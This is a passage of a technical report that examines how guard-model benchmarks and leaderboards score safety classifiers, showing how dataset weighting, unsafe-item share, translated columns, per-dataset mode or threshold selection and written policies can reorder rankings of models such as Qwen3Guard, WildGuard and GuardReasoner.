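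Some benchmarks also include harmless prompts that look dangerous, to catch models that flag too readily. The safe prompts in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) are meant to complement test sets that mostly cover unsafe ones. *XSTest* has 25 safe questions for each of ten types, such as words with a second meaning, violence in video games and historical events, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by editing the safe questions. For example, it contrasts "kill a Python process" with "kill a person", so a model that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one of the two wrong.

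In GuardBench, the problem does show up on XSTest, where Bassani and Sanchez point to Llama Guard Defensive's relatively low F1 of 0.783 as a sign of possibly exaggerated caution. But XSTest is only one of 28 sets in an equal-weight average, so MD-Judge's advantage of 0.075 on it amounts to less than 0.003 in the average, while Llama Guard Defensive gains 0.024 from the unsafe-only sets. XSTest would need about seven times the weight of any other set for the two models to tie (own calculation from the main results table).

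In a more extreme example, one invented model is perfect on XSTest, and another flags all 250 harmless prompts along with the 200 unsafe ones. The second model scores 0.615 on XSTest, which lowers its 28-set average by 0.014. Two more percentage points of recall on each of the unsafe-only sets can offset this loss.

XSTest has more influence on an average that covers fewer datasets. It is one of the three datasets in Artificial Analysis' comparison, so it makes up a third of the average there. It has no weight in the prompt averages of Rao and colleagues and of Qwen, because both use XSTest only for judging responses.

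Many developers report false positives separately instead. In an appendix, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives a false positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest for its guard model, Arbiter. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports a lower rate for its model, also in an appendix. These figures are useful to readers who check the appendices, but they do not affect the headline average. Excessive flagging is much easier to spot in *Poly-Guard* (2025), which puts recall, the false positive rate and F1 side by side, and in *TRACE*, which lists the rates of missed and wrongly flagged items separately.

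XSTest is also a weaker check on models whose developers trained them for it. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes using language models to generate harmless training prompts in all ten of XSTest's categories. Rao and colleagues did much the same for WildGuard. Such training may well teach a model to read more carefully, but success on XSTest is then weaker evidence of how the model handles other kinds of harmless prompt. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result does not necessarily show a strength that generalizes, and that their prompts are short, simple questions in English.

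*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests guard models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text an AI system reads. The Granite model wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.54%. ShieldGemma and the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had no false positives.

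A safe-only set has the opposite defect. A guard model that never flags anything would also score perfectly on NotInject, so ShieldGemma's result means little without its recall on comparable unsafe prompts. Averaging an unsafe-only set with a safe-only one does not fully solve this, because a model may tell the two sets apart by topic or style, which is harder to do with XSTest's closely matched pairs.

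### How the unsafe share changes the order

The same problem arises on test sets with many safe items if models are ranked by recall alone. Harsh and colleagues rank 14 guard models this way on a benchmark that is 54.7% unsafe, arguing that missed harm is worse than a false alarm. A model that flagged everything would rank first. PoliteGuard, a small politeness classifier, flags 59% of the unsafe items and 54% of the safe ones, so it barely distinguishes the two. It still ranks ninth, two places above ShieldGemma, which flags 45% of the unsafe items but only 12% of the safe ones (false positive rates were calculated for this report from the main results table and the item counts).

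F1 accounts for false positives, but it also depends on the share of unsafe examples in the test set. Harsh and colleagues tested this by accident when they checked their labels. For their ranking, they label a RealToxicityPrompts item unsafe if its toxicity score is above 0.5. They recalculated the results with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, without changing the texts or the guard models' answers.

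Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cuts the unsafe share of the whole benchmark from 90.6% to 24.4%. In RealToxicityPrompts alone, the share falls from 89% to 11% (calculated here from the table of dataset composition by threshold). The F1 scores of the five models with the highest recall are as published, and the last row is calculated here from the same table.

| | Threshold 0.3 (90.6% unsafe) | Threshold 0.5 (54.7% unsafe) | Threshold 0.7 (24.4% unsafe) |
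|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.819 | 0.756 | 0.494 |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.525 |
| WildGuard | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.531 |
| MD-Judge | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.543 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.553 |
| Flag everything | 0.951 | 0.707 | 0.393 |

The order of the five guard models by F1 at a threshold of 0.7 is the exact reverse of their order at 0.3. Among all 14 models, Qwen3Guard drops from first to tenth, while ShieldGemma climbs from eleventh to third (own ranking from the full table of threshold results). Harsh and colleagues write that the rankings are stable, which is true of the top place for recall, held by Qwen3Guard at every threshold, but they do not mention the reversal in F1.

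The paper also defends the 0.5 threshold by saying that F1 peaks there, but in its table F1 is highest at 0.4 for all five of these models. Even a peak at 0.5 would be weak support, because the F1 score for flagging everything also changes with the threshold.

The threshold lowers the unsafe share by relabeling mildly toxic texts as safe, which also makes the remaining unsafe items easier to catch. This raises Qwen3Guard's recall from 71% to 92%. To separate the two effects, one can hold each model's recall and false positive rate fixed and change only the unsafe share. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) explains that neither rate depends on how common unsafe items are.

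*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models' behavior, gives a formula for this, called calibrated F1. For recall r, false positive rate f and a chosen unsafe share π, it is

$$F_1(\pi) = \frac{2r}{1 + r + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,f}$$

The factor (1−π)/π is the number of safe items per unsafe item. When 90.6% of the items are unsafe, it is about 0.1, so false positives barely lower the score. When 24.4% are unsafe, it is about 3.1.

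At the rates measured with the 0.5 threshold, Qwen3Guard ranks first when 90.6% of the items are unsafe, with an F1 of 0.890, and Granite Guardian ranks last with 0.803. When 24.4% are unsafe, Qwen3Guard ranks last with 0.515, behind Nemotron Safety (0.564), Granite Guardian (0.558), WildGuard (0.534) and MD-Judge (0.529) (own calculation from the main results table and the item counts). Changing the share of unsafe items is therefore enough to move the leader to last place, but the ranking reverses completely only if the labels change too. Qwen3Guard falls because it flags 46% of the safe items, compared with 25% for Granite Guardian.

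A leaderboard could use this formula to adjust the scores on all its mixed sets to the same share of unsafe items, perhaps one close to the share in a deployer's live traffic. This doesn't work for an unsafe-only set, because the formula needs a false positive rate, which can't be measured without safe items.

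## How datasets are weighted in the average

Even if every test set has a good mix of safe and unsafe items, the leaderboard's maker must still decide how much each set counts. Switching averaging rules can move the leader of a published table to sixth place or raise a model's average by eight points, even though no model's answers have changed.

### From first place to sixth

Harsh and colleagues rank 14 guard models by pooled recall, a weighted mean of the recalls $R_d$ on their four datasets. Each dataset's weight is its number of unsafe items $u_d$:

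$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_d u_d R_d}{\sum_d u_d}$$

RealToxicityPrompts has 73% of the weight and BeaverTails 27%, while StrongREJECT and HarmBench together have 0.6%. The next table shows the five models with the highest pooled recall. The last column was calculated for this report from the paper's table of recall by dataset, and the other columns are as published.

| | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | Pooled recall | Equal-weight average |
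|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 31,583 | 11,553 | 154 | 103 | | |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.800 | 0.948 | 0.546 | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.823 |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.730 | 0.883 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.773 | 0.901 |
| WildGuard | 0.666 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.738 | 0.899 |
| MD-Judge | 0.622 | 0.942 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.709 | 0.889 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.624 | 0.856 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.688 | 0.868 |

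Qwen3Guard leads by almost seven points on pooled recall but comes last of these five when the datasets are weighted equally. Among all 14 models it drops to sixth, because DynaGuard also passes it with 0.857. EthicalEye, the small toxicity classifier, falls from eighth to thirteenth, and GuardReasoner 3B rises from tenth to seventh (own calculation from the full table of recall by dataset).

Qwen3Guard drops under equal weighting because it missed 70 of the 154 StrongREJECT items. Those misses lower its pooled recall by less than 0.002 but its equal-weight average by 0.114, since equal weighting makes one StrongREJECT item count as much as 205 unsafe items from RealToxicityPrompts. If Qwen3Guard had caught 48 of the 70, it would lead under both weighting rules (own calculation from the same table).

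Harsh and colleagues suggest that Qwen3Guard's low StrongREJECT score reflects a bias specific to that dataset. A fault in the run is also possible, since the other four models caught all 154 items and Qwen3Guard missed nothing in HarmBench. Sampling error is an unlikely cause. The 95% margin of error for a sample that size is about eight points on the StrongREJECT score, or two points on the equal-weight average, which is too little to restore Qwen3Guard's lead.

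Harsh and colleagues check whether the mix of sources drives the results by comparing RealToxicityPrompts with the other three datasets combined, and they conclude that the rankings are consistent across the two groups. This is nearly true for Qwen3Guard, which has the highest recall on RealToxicityPrompts and trails MD-Judge by about eight items out of 11,810 on the other group, merged item by item (own calculation from the table of recall by dataset). But BeaverTails makes up 98% of that second group and StrongREJECT only 1.3%, so the check could not reveal Qwen3Guard's weakness on StrongREJECT. Its ranking can therefore hold across both groups and still fall sharply when each dataset counts equally.

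Neither rule is clearly right here. A pooled average mostly measures agreement with the toxicity scores behind RealToxicityPrompts, while equal weighting bases half of the result on 257 prompts.

Equal weighting also requires choosing what to weight equally. The paper gives recall for eight categories of harm as well as for four sources. When the categories are weighted equally, Qwen3Guard returns to first place with an average recall of 0.854, ahead of Nemotron Safety with 0.798 (own calculation from the table of recall by category). The StrongREJECT prompts are spread across much larger categories, so the 70 misses again have almost no effect on the average.

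### Weighting by sample size

The sample-weighted average that Liu and colleagues use for prompts gives ToxicChat 41% of the weight, while SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts together get 5%. With equal weights, those two small sets would get a third. The next table shows nine of the 20 models with complete scores, with ranks in brackets. The equal-weight averages and all ranks were calculated for this report from the paper's table of F1 scores on prompts. That table lacks Llama Guard 3's score on AegisSafetyTest, so the score used here comes from the paper's table of corrected labels.

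| | Sample-weighted F1, as published | Equal-weight F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.1 (1) | 86.9 (1) |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 80.8 (2) | 86.6 (2=) |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 78.0 (3) | 83.7 (5) |
| WildGuard | 78.0 (4) | 86.6 (2=) |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 77.7 (5) | 85.8 (4) |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 73.8 (8) | 78.6 (12) |
| o1-preview | 69.4 (12) | 80.2 (8) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.8 (13) | 73.6 (15) |
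| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.5 (14) | 79.8 (10) |

GuardReasoner 8B stays first, but its lead over WildGuard shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.3. Almost all of the published lead comes from ToxicChat, where GuardReasoner 8B scores eight points higher. WildGuard scores seven points higher on the HarmBench prompts, but under sample weighting that adds only a quarter of a point to its average.

The 1B model gains eight points from the change in weighting because it scores 99 on SimpleSafetyTests and 96 on the HarmBench prompts. Other models also do well on these small sets, so most averages rise. An average from the GuardReasoner paper therefore can't be compared directly with an equal-weight average from the WildGuard or Qwen paper, even if the datasets are the same.

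The first two places on responses do not change, but WildGuard rises from fifth to third. BeaverDam, a guard model trained on BeaverTails, drops from seventh to tenth. BeaverDam scores highest on BeaverTails, which supplies 39% of the response items (own calculation from the table of F1 scores on responses and the table of benchmark sizes).

For their headline figure, Liu and colleagues weight datasets by sample size within each task, then take the plain mean of three tasks: judging prompts, judging responses and detecting refusals. Refusal detection, with 2,276 items, therefore counts as much as judging prompts, with 6,987. GuardReasoner 8B beats Llama Guard 3 8B by 20.8 points on this measure. Without refusal detection, the lead would be 14.4 points (own calculation from the table of averages by task). Llama Guard labels text safe or unsafe and has no label for refusals, so the comparison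 on that task is hardly fair to it.

In the comparison by Artificial Analysis, ToxicChat supplies 70% of the prompts but makes up only a third of the average because the three datasets are weighted equally. One XSTest prompt counts as much as 11 ToxicChat prompts (own calculation from the published prompt counts). Equal weighting gives more influence to hand-built tests and less to ToxicChat, the only one of the three made up of real user traffic.

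Weighting datasets by their number of prompts has a reasonable statistical justification, since a score on 100 prompts is noisier than a score on 3,000. But a dataset's size often reflects its maker's budget and how easy the items were to collect, which have little to do with how much a deployer should care about them.

### Counting translations

The live GuardBench leaderboard has one column for English prompts, one for English responses, and four for machine-translated prompts. With equal weights, prompts make up five-sixths of the average, and the translated prompts alone make up two-thirds.

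A compromise between this rule and an English-only average is to average the prompt scores across all five languages, then give that result and the response score equal weight. We calculated the two right-hand columns of the next table from the live leaderboard, with ranks among its 15 models in brackets.

| | Six columns, as published | All prompts as one column, plus responses | English columns only |
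|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 86.4 (1) | 86.3 (1) | 88.2 (1) |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 85.5 (2) | 85.0 (3) | 87.3 (2) |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 82.2 (5) | 80.8 (6) | 81.9 (8) |
| MD-Judge | 74.3 (11) | 78.9 (9) | 86.0 (5) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 70.8 (15) | 73.4 (12) | 77.6 (12) |

There is a good case for counting languages separately, because guard models differ greatly in how well they perform outside English. In the tests by Bassani and Sanchez, MD-Judge's F1 fell from 0.861 on the English reference set to 0.683 in German and 0.664 in Italian. Llama Guard Defensive fell only from 0.850 to 0.819 in both languages. An English-only average would hide this difference, which deployers with German or Italian users need to know about.

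A guard model that does well in English may not do well in other languages, though a model trained only on English sometimes can. IBM trained Granite Guardian on English data only. Prasanna Sattigeri, who led the project, told IBM Research that its multilingual scores show how strong the underlying language model was.

The case for counting four columns separately in the average is weaker. The German and French columns rank the 15 models almost identically, with only two pairs of adjacent models swapping places (own comparison from the live leaderboard). The French score therefore adds little information about which model is better once the German score is known.

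A standard formula shows how much repeated measurements are worth. If $k$ scores are equally noisy and each pair has correlation $\rho$, their mean is as precise as the mean of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent scores. With four columns and an assumed correlation of 0.9, that is 1.08, so four columns would provide barely more evidence than one. The average nevertheless gives them four times the weight.

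Translation also copies any labeling mistake in an English prompt into four more columns, and a machine-translated prompt may not resemble what a German user would write. Bassani and Sanchez found that their translation model struggled with long texts, so they translated no responses and left out MITRE, a set of technical prompts about cyberattacks. The two-thirds of the board's average that comes from other languages therefore covers only prompts.

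According to the board's description, its response column contains only single-turn conversations. GuardBench's six multi-turn datasets, with about 46,000 items, therefore have no weight in that column's average (own count from the GuardBench paper's table of datasets). IBM Research, however, described the board's averages as scores across GuardBench's 40 datasets.

### Datasets that share prompts

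Double counting is harder to spot when datasets with different names come from the same source. For example, GuardBench's UnsafeQA pairs answers with unsafe prompts that Bassani and Sanchez took from 20 of the benchmark's own prompt sets. Those sets contain about 11,090 unsafe prompts, half the number of pairs in UnsafeQA (own calculation from the table of datasets), so each prompt probably appears in UnsafeQA twice, once with a safe answer and once with an unsafe one.

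UnsafeQA and BeaverTails are GuardBench's only single-turn conversation sets, and their combined size matches the "33k+" items in the live board's response column. If the column consists of these two sets, UnsafeQA makes up two-thirds of it. A harmful request from AdvBench, one of the 20 source sets, could appear on the board seven times, once in English, once in each of four translations, and once with each of two answers.

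Some of these repeats add information, because in UnsafeQA the guard model has to judge the answer. A model that looked only at the request would flag both answers and get an F1 of 0.67. The pairs test a separate skill, but they use the same topics and wording as the prompt sets, so UnsafeQA omits any kind of harm that the original requests omit. A model trained on those requests may also have an advantage in all six columns.

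An average over GuardBench's individual datasets would have a similar problem. It would count HarmfulQA twice, once as 1,960 questions and once as 16,459 conversations. In an equal-weight average over the 28 English prompt sets, four small sets from a single paper, with 518 prompts in total, would get 14% of the weight, four times as much as ToxicChat with its 5,083 prompts (own calculation from the table of datasets). The GuardReasoner paper includes WildGuardTest in all three task averages, with different labels for largely the same prompt-response pairs.

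Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, built a guard model for Russian and English and tested it on prompt injections in both languages. They warn that the two test sets are translations of the same 4,417 items and "not independent benchmarks". Their model catches 99.9% of the injections in Russian and 88% in English, so separate scores can be informative even when datasets share a source. But part of that gap may come from training overlap, because they found at least 27% of the Russian set in their training data.

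A leaderboard can handle such cases by grouping datasets that share a source, averaging the scores within each group, and then averaging the group averages. The leaderboard's maker still has to decide which datasets to group together.

### Multiplying the scores

An ordinary average lets a high score on one dataset make up for a low score on another. For *CircleGuardBench*, White Circle limits this by multiplying the F1 scores and then applying penalties for moderation errors and slow responses. Its description of the parts fits this formula:

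$$S = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} m_i\right)(1-e)\,t, \qquad t = 1-(1-r)\,n$$

Here $m_i$ are the $k$ F1 scores and $e$ is the share of evaluations that ended in an error. The normalized runtime $n$ goes from 0 for the fastest runtime to 1 for the slowest acceptable runtime, and $r$ is 0.7. White Circle specifies that a model with perfect accuracy and no errors gets at most 0.7 if it exceeds the time limit. The factor $1-e$ and the straight line between the two ends of the runtime scale are assumptions, chosen because they are the simplest forms that fit.

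The next table uses invented F1 scores for five datasets and assumes no errors and no runtime penalty. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, so it ranks the models in the same order as the product.

| Five F1 scores | Equal-weight average | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.328 |
| four at 0.90, one at 0.50 | 0.820 | 0.800 | 0.328 |
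| four at 0.90, one at 0.40 | 0.800 | 0.765 | 0.262 |
| four at 0.90, one at 0.10 | 0.740 | 0.580 | 0.066 |

In the last row, one low score cuts the product to a fifth of what it would be with 0.80 on every dataset, while the equal-weight average falls by only six points. A score of zero on any dataset makes the whole product zero. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.20 doubles the product, but raising one from 0.80 to 0.90 increases it by only an eighth. The product therefore gives the most influence to the dataset where a model scores lowest, whether the cause is a dangerous gap in the model, bad labels or a faulty prompt template.

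Multiplying the scores can also break ties. GuardReasoner 3B and WildGuard have the same equal-weight average on prompts, but their products are 0.407 and 0.399 (own calculation from the table of F1 scores on prompts). WildGuard's lower score on ToxicChat and higher score on the HarmBench prompts almost cancel out, so its smaller product comes mainly from AegisSafetyTest, where it scores 89.4 and GuardReasoner 3B scores 91.4.

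A product also shrinks as a benchmark adds datasets. A model with 0.90 on everything would get 0.59 with five scores and 0.35 with ten, so totals are not comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of datasets. The runtime penalty is capped at 30% regardless of the number of datasets. White Circle says that a fast model with 0.95 accuracy can beat a slower, perfect one. If the fast model has no penalty and the perfect one has the full 30%, this is true for up to six scores of 0.95 but not for seven (own calculation from the formula).

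HiveTrace combines the scores in three steps. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of recall and the share of safe items that a model passes, so a model that flags everything gets zero on any dataset with both safe and unsafe items. It then takes the harmonic mean within each group of related datasets, so that easy datasets can't hide a bad result on the same topic. A group of two datasets with scores of 0.90 and 0.30 would score 0.45, compared with 0.60 under a simple average. Finally, HiveTrace takes the geometric mean across groups. Grouping also prevents a topic from gaining weight merely because it has more datasets.

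Even so, the choice of groups affects the ranks. Oblakov and colleagues compare 35 guard models by the geometric mean of 19 group scores, and their own model comes third with 0.743. Three of the groups are in-house test sets that they used during development. On the 16 public groups alone, the model scores 0.715 and comes fifth. The two published averages imply a geometric mean of about 0.91 on the in-house groups (own calculation). Including these groups, with 3/19 of the weight, moves the model up two places.

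## Settings chosen for each model and dataset

To score a guard model, an evaluator must choose its mode, its threshold, the wording of its prompt and how to interpret any label other than "safe" or "unsafe". Keeping these settings the same for every dataset tests a configuration that a deployer could run. If the evaluator instead chooses new settings for each dataset after seeing the results, the average score is higher, but there may be no single configuration that achieves it.

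### Picking the better mode on each benchmark

Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe. Qwen uses "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe.

The next table compares the F1 scores that Qwen published for the 8B model on English prompts with those of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a multilingual guard model from another team. We calculated the strict and loose averages from that table.

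| | Strict | Loose | Better mode | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| AegisSafetyTest | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench prompts | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
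| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

The 90.0 that Qwen reports is an average that takes the score from the better mode on each benchmark. Qwen discloses this in a note under the table but not in the caption of the summary chart on the report's first page. When either mode is used for every benchmark, PolyGuard comes first, ahead of all versions of Qwen3Guard, including the 4B and 0.6B versions that are second and third in the published ranking. The 0.6B version also falls behind WildGuard (own calculation from the same table).

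The size of the gain follows from a simple identity. If a model scores $S_d$ in strict mode and $L_d$ in loose mode on dataset $d$, then

$$\max(S_d, L_d) = \frac{S_d + L_d}{2} + \frac{|S_d - L_d|}{2}$$

The better-mode average is therefore the midpoint of the two fixed-mode averages plus a bonus of half the mean gap between the modes. For the 8B model, the mean gap is 7.5 points, so the bonus is 3.7 points (own calculation from the same table). A model whose two modes differ widely gets a large bonus, even if some of the difference is chance, and a model with only one mode gets none.

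In an experiment in the same report, the third label, "controversial", improves the average score only if someone picks the mode separately for each dataset. Qwen trained a 4B model without the label, and it averages 85.8 on the seven prompt sets. The matching model with the label averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 with the better mode on each set (own calculation from the table comparing the two models).

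On English responses, by contrast, the 8B model leads in either mode. It averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard, the best of the other models (own calculation from the table of response scores).

On a multilingual response benchmark, Qwen even chose the mode separately for each language, using strict mode for Japanese and Korean and loose mode for the rest. This raises the average score by less than 0.1 points (own calculation from the table of multilingual response scores), but it is harder to justify because all the labels come from one benchmark.

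### Whether a deployer could choose as well

Qwen's defense, that the datasets follow different policies, is reasonable. WildGuard, for example, fits AegisSafetyTest well but flags too much in OpenAI's moderation set. Qwen suggests that some dataset makers let borderline prompts through because they expect the main model to answer safely, while others want to block such prompts at the source. No single mode can match both policies. A deployer with a permissive policy would choose loose mode, so a strict-mode score on a permissive dataset is a poor guide to the results that deployer would get. If each dataset represents a different deployer, 90.0 is the average score when every deployer chooses the right mode.

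The deployers, however, would have to choose a mode before seeing any labels, whereas the published average of 90.0 is based on modes chosen using the test labels. If they chose the wrong mode every time, the average would be 82.5, slightly below the 82.9 of NVIDIA's NemoGuard. To beat PolyGuard's average, they would need to be right about 60% of the time (own calculation from the table of English prompt scores, assuming the same chance of being right on each dataset). That is not a demanding standard, and a dataset's labeling guidelines may often be enough to meet it, but reaching 90.0 would require the right choice on all seven datasets.

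The comparison is also uneven, because Qwen gave each competitor only one score per dataset. ShieldGemma, for example, can output a probability, so an evaluator could have picked a strict or loose threshold for it on each dataset too.

*FlexGuard* (2026) describes a fairer procedure. Its benchmark has three levels of strictness, and for each level the evaluators chose a threshold for every open-source baseline that outputs safe or unsafe. They used a validation split, a set of labeled examples kept apart from the test items. Even with these thresholds, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower at the loose level than at the strict one. Some of that drop probably comes from the smaller share of unsafe items under a looser standard, which reduces F1 by itself. Still, changing the threshold may not bring the score back up for a deployer with a loose policy.

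### Turning three labels into two

Harsh and colleagues used one mode throughout and counted "controversial" as unsafe because, they argue, a live system has to either block or allow each item. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard would not rank first by recall. The next table adds two other measures, with ranks among the 14 models in brackets. We calculated the last row and the ranks by F1 from the paper's main results, its table on the controversial label and the item counts.

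| | Controversial = unsafe | Controversial = safe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84% (1) | 47% (10) |
| F1 | 76% (2) | 61% (8) |
| Mean of recall and the share of safe items passed | 69% (7) | 70% (5) |

Qwen3Guard ranks higher by the last measure when "controversial" counts as safe. It misses many more unsafe items, but its false positive rate falls from 46% to 7% and its precision becomes the highest of any model in the study. The case for counting "controversial" as unsafe therefore depends on ranking by recall.

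Harsh and colleagues had to make similar decisions for other models. PoliteGuard, the politeness classifier, has four labels, and they counted only "impolite" as unsafe. DuoGuard gives a probability for each of 12 kinds of harm, and they counted an item as unsafe if any probability was above 0.5.

An evaluator can avoid choosing a mode by listing both. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba on its own guard model, lists each size of Qwen3Guard twice, once in strict mode and once in loose mode. These are the average F1 scores it reports for four of the 16 rows.

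| | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | PolyGuard | YuFeng-XGuard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 78.1 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| General responses | 82.6 | 83.6 | 72.8 | 85.7 |
| Multilingual prompts | 65.8 | 85.7 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| Multilingual responses | 82.6 | 78.5 | 76.8 | 83.8 |
| Attack prompts | 78.6 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 97.6 |

On the ten general prompt sets, Qwen3Guard 8B ranks fifth in loose mode and sixth in strict mode, both behind PolyGuard. Using the better mode on each set would raise its score to 81.9 and its rank to third, within a point of YuFeng-XGuard 8B. On multilingual prompts, strict mode ranks first and loose mode ninth, but loose mode does better on multilingual responses (own calculations from the tables of general and multilingual scores). A deployer could reasonably use strict mode for prompts and loose mode for responses, since these are separate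 checks. Separate rows show what is lost by choosing either mode, although they also let one model take two places in the ranking.

*YuFeng-XGuard* uses a threshold of 0.5 for its own model on prompts and 0.8 on responses, on all datasets. If the developers chose these values using test scores, the model would have an advantage similar to Qwen3Guard's, but probably smaller, because the same threshold applies to every dataset in a task.

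A third approach is to average the two modes, as Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0*, the model card for a 3-billion-parameter guard model, does for Qwen3Guard. In a copy of the card hosted by FriendliAI, Shieldstral averages 87.8 on five prompt sets and Qwen3Guard 8B averages 84.5 (own calculation from the table of prompt scores). By Qwen's published scores, Qwen3Guard would also average 87.8 if it could use its better mode on each set. The two sets of scores come from different test runs, but Qwen's scores average 84.3 across both modes, so averaging the modes accounts for nearly all of the difference (own calculation from both tables). The averaged score is what a deployer could expect from choosing a mode at random, so it is a cautious estimate for anyone who knows their own policy.

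### Native templates and a common policy

The prompt is harder to standardize than the mode, because guard models get their policies in different ways. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, a traditional classifier is trained on labeled examples without the written policy behind them, and has to infer that policy from the examples. Newer models such as gpt-oss-safeguard take the deployer's written policy as input, along with the text to classify. Mistral AI, whose Shieldstral also works this way, argues that no single set of harm categories is correct for every application.

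Artificial Analysis ran each model the way its developer documents, which led to four groups.

| What the model received | Models |
|---|---|
| The prompt in the model's own chat template or API | Qwen3Guard 8B, Llama Guard 3 and 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, OpenAI's moderation service |
| The template from the developer's documentation | WildGuard, two older Nemotron models |
| A broad policy by Artificial Analysis | gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian 4.1, ShieldGemma 9B |
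| A short classifier instruction by Artificial Analysis | OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models |

All the models from NVIDIA, the partner in the comparison, are in the first two groups. This placement follows from their documentation and is not a sign of special treatment. But the grouping can favor those models, as well as others in the same groups, because a classifier may have learned a test set's definition of harm from similar training data, while models in the third group have to rely on a policy whose author deliberately left out hints about the datasets.

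A policy-driven model can apply its policy correctly and still be scored as wrong on a dataset. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents such a model, defines the task so that the model may label a risk safe if the policy doesn't cover it. On a public test set, the same answer counts as an error if the dataset's makers considered the item unsafe.

The policies that Artificial Analysis wrote also differ. Granite Guardian's instructions list jailbreak attempts as harmful but gpt-oss-safeguard's do not, so the two models could disagree about a jailbreak with no other harmful content even if both followed their instructions perfectly. Artificial Analysis points out that ShieldGemma's guideline is broader than the four kinds of harm its developer advertises, but the guideline omits one of the four, sexual content.

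In other cases a written policy can help. gpt-oss-safeguard got a policy under which mentioning a sensitive topic is safe if the user doesn't seek to enable harm, while Llama Guard got no such guidance. One of the policy's examples is a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history. XSTest, which makes up a third of the average, tests much the same distinction and includes harmless questions about historical events.

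The wording of a policy can change many decisions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four language models a strict and then a more lenient set of rules for judging the same items. Between 32.0% and 70.5% of their verdicts changed, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe. The models were right to respond to the rules, but an evaluator could move a policy-driven model up or down the ranking by writing a slightly stricter or looser policy. These were general-purpose models, so the effect may be larger or smaller for specialized guard models.

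Results for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B differ a lot between evaluations. *YuFeng-XGuard* gave it a policy consisting of the labeling standards written for YuFeng-XGuard's own training data. On the four prompt sets that appear in both *YuFeng-XGuard* and Shieldstral's model card, gpt-oss-safeguard averages 79.9 in *YuFeng-XGuard* and 83.9 in the model card (own calculation from the two tables of prompt scores). The policy may explain part of the difference, but Mistral AI also set the model to its highest reasoning effort, and the two teams may have used different revisions of ToxicChat.

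Harsh and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard separate policies for each category of harm, and it caught only 25% of unsafe items. They also used a simplified prompt that asked GuardReasoner for a one-word verdict, although Liu and colleagues had trained it to reason before answering. It ranked tenth, but that result is weak evidence of how well it does when it can reason.

A neutral setup is hard to define. If every model received the same policy, classifiers trained on a fixed set of harms would be used in a way their developers never intended. Native templates can't be used for every model either, because ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard need a policy. An evaluator could write a policy for each dataset from the guidelines its annotators followed. This would give policy-driven models information that other models may have learned from training data, but the setting would still be chosen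 separately for each dataset. That choice would be easier to defend if the evaluator wrote and published the policies before running any model.

FriendliAI's copy of the Shieldstral card advises deployers to put the evaluation context and level of strictness in the model's instructions and keep both the same across a product. A score from one fixed setting is therefore more relevant to a product with a single policy than a score from settings chosen for each dataset, provided the fixed setting suits that policy.

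### Mozilla's rules for comparing scores

Mozilla.ai, a company owned by the Mozilla Foundation, maintains any-guardrail, a software library that runs many guard models through a common interface. *Introducing any-guardrail* reports a frequent complaint that guard models work poorly in a company's own setting, sometimes because their harm categories don't match its needs. The library's documentation includes a registry of scores. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the registry treats two scores as comparable only if all of these match:

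- the dataset revision, so that results on two versions of ToxicChat stay apart;
- the label mapping, such as whether "controversial" counts as unsafe;
- the metric;
- the threshold policy, which separates F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 from F1 at the best threshold for that test set;
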